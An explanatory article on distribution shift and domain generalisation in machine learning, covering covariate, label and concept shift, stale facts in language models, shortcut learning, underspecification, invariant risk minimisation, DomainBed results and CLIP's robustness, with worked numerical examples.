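# Why AI models generalise poorly to new domains, and what continual learning and model elasticity would require

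## Training data, domains and the ways they can differ

In machine learning, generalisation means giving correct answers on examples that were not in the training data. Most current AI systems generalise well to new examples that resemble that data, but less reliably to new domains. A domain is a setting with its own mix of inputs and correct answers, such as a particular hospital, kitchen or type of document. Further training on a new domain often helps, but it can also damage abilities the system already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning research looks for ways to learn from changing data while keeping earlier abilities. Poor generalisation to new domains and catastrophic forgetting both stem from how neural networks learn.

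### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. They hold everything the network retains from its training.

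Training requires examples, each a pair of an input x and a correct answer y, and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the network's output f(x) is from y. For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the word or word fragment that comes next; the loss is high when the model gave the actual continuation a low probability. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and then moves each weight a little the other way:

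new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a network has a single weight w and output w × x, and is trained on the example x = 2, y = 6 with the squared error as loss. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. More steps move w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Real training updates all the weights together in this way, using a small batch of examples at each step and no data from outside the training set.

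Developers of large models usually train in stages. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses broad data such as a large share of the public web. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and is shorter, using narrower data such as medical records or examples of helpful answers. After release the weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen", and the model's answers depend only on what users and operators put into the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simple example of the same practice, in which a manufacturer trains a cat detector, builds it into a door that admits only cats, and never updates it again.

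### What a held-out test measures

Low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of learning. A program that stored every example and looked up the answers would make no errors on them but would have to guess at everything else. Developers therefore set aside part of the data before training and measure the model's errors on it.

Developers want to know a model's expected loss over everything it may meet, which is the average loss under P(x, y), the joint probability of input x and correct answer y. They can't observe this directly, but they can estimate it by averaging the loss over n held-out examples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the standard deviation of a measured error rate is at most one percentage point with about 2,500 test examples, and at most half a point with 10,000. These figures assume that the developers fixed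 the model before they looked at the test. If they keep adjusting the model and testing it on the same examples, information from the test leaks into the design, and the score overstates the model's performance.

Standard training and testing assume that all examples are independent draws from a single distribution, the same one the model will face in use. Independence fails when, say, ten scans of one patient are counted as ten separate cases. The assumption of a single distribution fails more often. Mason, in *Few-shot learning in changing domains*, describes the standard practice as testing on held-out data from the dataset used for training, and notes that people then often want to use the model on data that is related but different. A held-out test, however large, does not measure performance on such data. In one case from the textbook, a company trained a roadside detector for self-driving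 cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on held-out images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine drew every roadside with the same texture and the detector had come to rely on it (a "shortcut").

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) behind the training data and the P(x, y) in use. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways, and the usual classification depends on which factor moves:

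P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x, and P(x | y) the reverse.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is then given cartoons of them. A drawn cat is still a cat, but its pixels look quite unlike anything in the training data.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an infection that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. P(y | x) also changes in this case, since the same fever is more likely to mean influenza during an epidemic.

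With concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Two newspapers in different cities may sort the same article differently, one as local news and the other as world news.

Whether to treat a change as covariate or label shift depends largely on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, so in diagnosis it is natural to expect P(x | y), the distribution of symptoms given the disease, to stay stable. Real changes are often mixtures of different shifts. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the same groups are present in new proportions.

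The classification matters in practice because labels are expensive, while unlabelled inputs accumulate as soon as a model is in use. A change in the inputs is fairly easy to detect without labels. Developers can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and if it succeeds, the inputs have shifted. Its output also estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, so developers can weight the old examples accordingly when they retrain. Reweighting fails for inputs that the training data lacks altogether. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and had taken its healthy samples from university students. Reweighting those samples could not help, because none came from healthy older men.

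Under label shift, simple arithmetic can give the class proportions in the new domain without any new labels, provided the classifier is reasonably accurate. Suppose a test flags 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 26% of everyone in a new town. If p is the infected share of the town, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p = 0.2.

Both corrections require knowing which kind of shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift. Concept shift is even harder to identify. If the meanings of "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the stream of photographs would look the same, so no analysis of unlabelled photographs could reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system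 because the change lies outside the learning procedure, and coping with it takes a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. This need for further learning is one of the main reasons to want continual learning.

### A fact that changed after training ended

These definitions come from classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and they fit language models less neatly, for example when a fact changes after training stops. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact drifted if its recorded answer today differs from the one at the model's training cutoff. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2, with a cutoff in September 2022, still named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania for 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro.

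When a new governor takes office, the question "Who governs Pennsylvania?" has a new right answer, which makes this concept shift. If the question includes the year, its right answer doesn't change, but the year may fall outside the period covered by the model's training data. That is closer to covariate shift. The distinction separates two failures that an ordinary test would lump together. A model may lack the new fact, or it may have learned both facts and give the old one when the question has no date.

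An administrative reform in Vietnam made it possible to tell these apart. On 1 July 2025 the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. They put each question in three forms: plain, after an "as of" date, and after a mention of the reorganisation. A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

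At least 20 models passed. Of the 26 that the researchers ran on their own machines, 25 failed, and these rarely named the new province however the prompt was worded. These models lacked the information, but supplying it in the prompt usually helped. Seven small models with no trace of the reform answered 71–98% of test questions correctly when the prompt included a passage written after the reform. When prompts contained both an old and a new passage, outdated answers returned in 14–30% of cases.

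Of the models that passed, fourteen gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions, but adding a date brought six of the 20 to 100%. A date carries no information about provinces, so the new map must already have been in the weights. Mentioning the reform is a less clean test because it invites guessing. MiniMax-M3, which failed the threshold, went from 0% to 43% when the question named the merger. The position of the date also mattered. With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the operator's standing instructions, 10 of 12 models still gave answers based purely on the old map 68–100% of the time. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight gave no such answers.

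One fair objection is that a question naming an abolished district arguably asks about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by using ward names from after the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, which supports the objection in their case. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before, which looks like a failure to use knowledge it had. One model can also show both faults. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among four models that could give the new province for 68–84% of affected wards, but the new ward for at most 4% of the renamed ones.

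Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activity of six models, with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, to predict which facts had changed after the cutoff. On facts it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.80–0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas measures of the models' confidence and consistency scored 0.49–0.56. The weights cannot contain an event from after the cutoff, so the classifier presumably picks up signs that a fact is of the kind that changes. It did, however, beat a baseline built on volatility. When only a fifth of the answers could be checked, it caught 63% of the stale facts, compared with 49% for the baseline. A model without the new answer may therefore still contain usable evidence that its old answer needs checking.

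### An unfamiliar game with its rules in the prompt

When a prompt gives the rules of a newly invented game and the current position, it contains everything needed to determine the legal moves. The input is new, but P(y | x) is stable as long as x means the whole prompt. If the game is an altered version of a familiar one, however, a model that ignores the rules and relies on the position alone faces concept shift, because a familiar position now has a different correct answer.

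In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,899 tasks based on invented, altered or obscure material, including game mechanics and the laws of fictional countries. Without that material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, GPT-5.1, the best of ten models from 2025, solved 23.7%. Missing information does not explain the remaining failures, since *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of what the answers had to contain to the prompt and classes only 0.4% as impossible to derive from it. It also reports limited gains from twelve methods, ranging from retrieval to checking. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied it in 61.5%, with many failures involving both errors.

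A solution counted only if it met all of its task's criteria, of which there were 16.6 on average. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would solve about 17% of such tasks, so the low score of 23.7% is compatible with a model that follows most of the rules most of the time.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logic language and compared their answers with an exact simulator. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the exact next state 95.6% of the time and the exact state after five moves 73.4% of the time. Five independent steps at 95.6% would give 80%, so much of the decline comes from small errors accumulating. Familiar names also helped. Five-move accuracy fell to 64.3% when the researchers replaced them with random strings,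 and to 52.3% when they used ordinary words with unrelated meanings.

One game, farmers, lacked two rules that common sense would supply, but the models played as if the rules were there. When asked directly whether the description contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed to the same two omissions. It had the relevant information but followed the usual pattern when simulating the game. A similar failure occurs in chess, where the rules are the same in every position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, even though it used about five times as much reasoning on these as on familiar ones.

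These game results all come from models released in 2025, so they don't establish a fixed limit. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, is harder in one respect, because the player has to discover the rules by acting. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that newer model in September 2026, and in December Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup. The tripling required no change to the weights, so how well a model uses information depends partly on what the surrounding software keeps available to it.

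## Why low error in training does not carry over

A model's error in a new domain depends on its error in the training domain, how much the two domains differ in ways that affect models of its kind, and whether any single rule could do well in both. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) combines these three quantities into an upper limit on the new-domain error. A held-out test from the training domain measures only the first, so a model can pass it and then fail almost completely elsewhere.

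### An upper limit on error in the new domain

The result concerns yes-or-no classification. Let H be a class of rules, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. For every rule h in H,

error of h in the new domain ≤ error of h in the training domain + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ in how often rules in H disagree. For each pair of rules, the disagreement rate is the fraction of inputs on which they give different answers. d is twice the largest difference in this rate between the two domains, across all pairs. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs because the calculation doesn't require the correct answers.

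The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the training domain and the new domain that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both domains, so training in one cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the other. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring λ usually requires some labels from the new domain.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape behind them. Suppose cows and camels are equally common and a classifier can use two features. The first is a stable feature, the animal's shape as the network detects it, which matches the label 85% of the time in every domain. The second is a shortcut, the background (grass for cows, sand for camels), which matches the label 95% of the time in the training domain but only 10%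 of the time in the new one, where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass. The two features are independent given the label.

A feature that agrees with the label with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the answer it points to. This is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the shape. Because the features are independent given the label, their contributions add up. The background's contribution is larger, so the best possible rule for the training domain always follows the background. Shape affects only the rule's confidence, which is 99% when the features agree and 77% when they conflict. The rule is 95% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the new domain. More photographs from the training domain would not help, since no other rule has a lower error there.

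Now let H contain just two rules:

| Rule | Error in training domain | Error in new domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Follow the shape | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The lower total gives λ = 0.30. The two rules disagree when exactly one is right. This happens in 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185 of cases in training and 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78 in the new domain. The change, 0.595, is half of d. For the background rule, the limit on error in the new domain is 0.05 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 0.945, and its true error there is 0.90.

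The proof compares a rule with the best joint rule, which here is the shape rule. In the new domain, the background rule can be wrong only where the shape rule is wrong (0.15) or where the two disagree (0.78), so its error is at most 0.93. That disagreement is 0.595 higher than in training, where the rules can disagree only when one of them is wrong, at most 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 of the time. Using this limit in place of the actual training disagreement gives 0.15 + 0.595 + 0.20 = 0.945 again.

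For the shape rule, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.15 + 0.595 + 0.30 = 1.045, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The rule's true error is only 0.15. Since d and λ are the same for every rule in the class, the formula ranks rules only by training error and puts the background rule ahead of the far better shape rule. It can show that a large failure is possible, but not which rule will fail. With finite samples, the theorem also adds an allowance for chance, about 0.19 for this tiny class with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain. For a network with millions of weights, the allowance is usually far above 1, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about failures than for predicting error rates.

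Training the network to produce internal features with the same distribution in both domains can reduce d, but it could also raise λ. In the example, cows and camels are equally common, so half the photographs in each domain show grass. A network that kept only the background would therefore have no divergence, but λ would rise from 0.30 to 0.95 because no rule that uses the background alone works in both domains. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an observation of this effect in practice, where a network trained to match features across domains had a much higher best joint error than an ordinary pre-trained one.

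A few labels from the new domain can help more. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted sum, α × error in the new domain + (1 − α) × error in the training domain. For the background rule this sum is 0.05 + 0.85α, and for the shape rule it is always 0.15, so shape has the lower sum once α exceeds about 0.12. But if α exceeds about 0.94, as it does when the new domain gets all the weight, a rule that does the opposite of the background has a lower sum than shape. That rule is right 90% of the time in the new domain but only 5% of the time in the old one. In the researchers' tests on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate weights also did better than using only old data, using only new data or weighting the two equally.

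### Shortcuts that the training data cannot rule out

In the cow example, the shortcut is more accurate than the stable feature in training, so low training error conflicts with good behaviour elsewhere. Networks also take shortcuts when there is no such conflict. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location.

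At least three rules solve the original task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller) or checking location. A held-out test with the same layout cannot show which one a network learned, but the network's design can rule some out. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut. Other designs and datasets lead to other shortcuts. Standard image classifiers relied so heavily on texture that they labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Animals also take shortcuts. Rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint.

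Gradient descent can favour a shortcut even when the stable feature is perfect. Suppose the animal's shape always agrees with the label and enters the network as +1 or −1. The background agrees 95% of the time but, because it fills more of the picture, enters as +3 or −3. If both weights start at zero, the first step under the usual logistic loss changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the shape and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the background. After this step, the background contributes 3 × 2.7 = 8.1 to the output for every 1 from the shape, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Only the 5% of examples in which they disagree push later steps the other way, so without such examples training would not correct the error.

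In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed linear classifiers mathematically. They found that classifiers trained by gradient descent rely on shortcuts even in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed, and traced this to two kinds of skew that a shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. The size of the weight needed to use a feature also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme case in which predicting from the true cause takes a weight of about a million, while predicting from a side effect of the answer takes only a tiny one. Training methods that settle on small weights will then use the side effect.

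### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

When many rules fit the data equally well, arbitrary details of training decide which one the network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out results. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other domains.

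Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day both for a disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and for one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. At the peak, about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 58% in the second. In the researchers' simulations, the starting value for D determined which pair of values the fitting procedure returned, and pairs that fitted the observed data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

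D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. Pre-training on a much larger image collection raised accuracy but did not remove the variation between copies. Accuracy across copies of a bigger model still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

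The pattern also held beyond photographs. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The team also fine-tuned the BERT language model 100 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between their judgements about professions and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

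Retraining with new seeds therefore helps to diagnose a failure. If the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, as in the cow example, every copy should show roughly the same defect. If the shortcut and the stable feature work equally well on that data, the copies will differ. Fixing the first kind of failure lowers accuracy in the training domain, from 95% to 85% when the cow classifier is made to rely on shape. In the second, underspecified case, a model that relies on the stable feature scores just as well on the original test, so developers can add tests or constraints without losing accuracy there.

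### The no-free-lunch argument

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, is the most general statement of the limits of data. If a task has eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the training set covers six of them, the other two can have four combinations of answers, all consistent with the training data. Across those four combinations, every method gets one of the two answers right on average, whether it is a careful method, a coin toss or a method that predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

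The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning answers to inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million inputs and two to the power of a million assignments, nearly all of which look random. Real tasks are not drawn at random from these assignments. For example, photographs that differ slightly usually show the same animal, and a method that relies on this will beat one that doesn't. So the theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good on real tasks, or that a network must fail in a new domain.

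It does show that success beyond the training data always depends on an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that data cannot replace assumptions. In the cow example, another new domain might have thick fog, with the landscape as informative as it was in training but shape agreeing with the label only half the time. The training photographs are the same, but following the background is now the right choice. It is impossible to tell from photographs of a single domain which of the two new domains the model will face.

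### Keeping only what holds in every training domain

Data from several domains can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the cow classifier has a second training domain, equally large, in which the background agrees with the label 80% of the time. Ordinary training pools the two domains. In the pooled data the background agrees with the label 87.5% of the time, which is still more than the shape's 85%, so the best pooled rule still follows the background and is right only 10% of the time in the new domain. Pooling discards the evidence that the background's relationship to the label changes between domains while the shape's does not. The correct log-odds weight for the background is 2.94 in the first domain and 1.39 in the second, whereas the correct weight for the shape is 1.73 in both.

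Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to make use of this difference. The idea is to look for internal features on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Solving this exactly is hard, so their practical version trains the network to minimise

the sum over training domains of: loss + k × (slope of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

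Here w is a dummy number that multiplies the network's output, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the output is the pooled log-odds for the background, which are +1.95 or −1.95 depending on the background. In the first domain these values are too close to zero, and the loss would fall if w rose to 1.51. In the second they are too far from zero, and the best w is 0.71. The slope of the loss at w = 1 is therefore not zero in either domain, so the penalty applies. An output based on shape has its lowest loss at w = 1 in both domains, so its penalty is zero. With a large enough k, the network's average training accuracy falls by 2.5 points and its accuracy in the new domain rises by 75 points.

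The researchers tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits built to have this structure. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A network trained the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A network trained with IRM was 70.8% accurate in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, where a network that saw the digits without colour did not do much better, at 73.0%.

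The accompanying theorem covers only linear relations, and the number of training domains it requires grows with the number of input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks, although two domains were enough in the digit experiment. The strength of the shortcut must also differ between domains. Splitting one dataset at random gives two domains in which the shortcut is equally strong, so IRM cannot detect it.

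### What happened under fair tuning

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to unseen domains, but they had tested them on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing the settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, which used seven image datasets, each divided into domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. They gave each of nine methods the same 20 random tries at finding good settings, repeated everything three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

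Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. CORAL matches simple statistics of the features across domains. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures for choosing settings. Ordinary training with a larger network, more varied image alterations and careful tuning also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets compared.

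On Colored MNIST, where IRM had done so well, its advantage depended on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. When they used accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three hidden domains and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used accuracy in the hidden domain itself, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. Held-out data from the training domains can favour the wrong model, as in the cow example, where a developer who compares models on such photographs sees 87.5% for background and 85% for shape, and picks background. IRM can find the stable feature, but a developer who tunes in the ordinary way can then reject it. Tuning on the hidden domain avoids this but uses information that a developer would not have, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid test. They argue that a method without its own way of choosing settings is incomplete.

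Their finding does not rule out a better method. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 59.9% for its own method in the domain with reversed colours, against 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether their datasets were the right ones. They point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few.

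### Do the tests contain harmful shortcuts?

Across many models and datasets, higher accuracy in the training domain tends to go with higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Some researchers took this as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern mostly reflects a poor choice of tests. They derived the conditions under which a change of domain exposes reliance on a shortcut, and found that most leading datasets show accuracy on the line, which suggests the datasets don't meet those conditions.

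In the cow example, if the background agreed with the label 90% of the time in the new domain instead of 10%, the shortcut would be less accurate than in training but still more accurate than shape, so a test in that domain would favour the shortcut. Only a domain where agreement falls below 85% can show that shape is the better choice. DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence against methods that remove shortcuts, since removing them may bring no benefit on most of its datasets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also found shortcuts in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments, so the concern extends to language models.

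Averaging can hide harmful shortcuts even where a test does contain them. Suppose the background is as reliable as in training for 90% of the new photographs and reversed for the other 10%. The background rule scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% and beats shape overall, although on the reversed photographs it is right 10% of the time and shape is right 85% of the time. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images like the reversed photographs. They found groups in which models with higher accuracy in the training domain did worse, and some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In a dataset from wildlife cameras, one of the misleading cues was daylight. A search through thousands of images could find such a group by chance, so it matters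 that these groups also made sense to a human observer.

Results for newer methods are mixed. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best of the newer methods, which divides the work among specialised parts of the network. That 3.5-point gain over ordinary training is larger than any on PACS in the original DomainBed comparison, where the maximum was 0.7 points, but differences between the underlying networks can also produce gaps this large. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) controls for these differences by freezing the main part of the network, so that all methods use the same features. Its method beat the others by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets. But when the researchers trained the whole network on PACS with photographs as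 the hidden domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four domains and leave little room for improvement, so this comparison does not show whether the gain survives full training.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) characterises the number of domains a learner must sample to do well in a random new one, using a property of the class of rules called the domain shattering dimension. The number of domains matters separately from the number of examples. A rule that fails in a fifth of all domains has a 51% chance of working in all three of three random training domains, and an 11% chance of working in all ten of ten. Adding a million photographs from the same three domains would not change the 51% figure.

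Models have difficulty learning which relations are stable when their training domains are too alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter to measure how much the training domains differ. In one of the settings they analyse, the number of examples needed to recover the stable relation grows with the inverse square of that parameter, so halving the separation quadruples the number required. They also show that even with enough data, finding the stable relation may take too much computation. If a certain problem of recovering sparse signals is as hard as they assume, there are tasks where an exhaustive search could find the stable relation from a moderate number of examples, but no algorithm with a practical running time could. These tasks are specially constructed, and the result doesn't show that ordinary image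 or text problems have the same difficulty.

The standard datasets are also weaker tests of generalisation now that developers start from networks with broad pre-training, because cartoons are not a new domain for a network that has already seen millions of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore proposed training from scratch or pre-training without labels, and testing on several hidden domains instead of one. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated. It also noted that CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, scores highly on these benchmarks without training on the task, and suggested that CLIP's pre-training data may have included the test material.

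## How far broad pre-training solves the problem

CLIP's high scores suggest that a simple remedy for distribution shift could be training on data so varied that hardly any domain is new. Testing this requires measuring robustness separately from ordinary accuracy, because a model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on new data too.

### Accuracy beyond what the original test predicts

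ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Years of tuning models against the original test images probably doesn't explain the drop, because the newest models would then have gained little on the new images. Instead, each point of progress on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the human judgements used to match the difficulty of the two sets. After their correction, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained.

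Because the old score predicted the new one so well, researchers could ask which models beat the prediction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fitted a curve β to ordinary ImageNet models. It gives the accuracy to expect under a shift from the accuracy on the original test. They defined:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on the original test)

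Suppose ordinary models that score 70% on the original test score 58% on new photographs, and those that score 80% score 69%. A model that scores 80% and 69% is more accurate than most but has no effective robustness, because it does no better on the new photographs than ordinary models with the same original score. A model that scores 70% and 65% has 7 points of effective robustness, the difference between its 65% and the 58% that ordinary models score.

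Nearly all of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested lay close to the curve. Methods that protected models against artificial changes, such as added blur, mostly did not help with natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data did help, but usually only a little. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and also found it in satellite images and wildlife photographs, although it was weak in some cases, including tissue slides from different hospitals.

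### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first well-known model to rise far above the curve. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. It classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no ImageNet labels. The best version and an ordinary network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 only 25.2%. On the re-made ImageNet test, where the shift is much smaller, CLIP's lead was under 6 points. Fitting a final classifier to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy under shift.

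CLIP differed from earlier models in the size and variety of its training set, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* and found that variety explained most of the gain in robustness. When they trained a network on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions, the captions added almost no robustness.

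That leaves open whether varied data teaches a model to cope with new domains or simply includes them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in two studies by removing training data and retraining CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the images that most resembled the test images, and accuracy stayed high overall. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they trained CLIP only on natural photographs, with no drawings or other renditions, and it did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore depended on having seen drawings in training.

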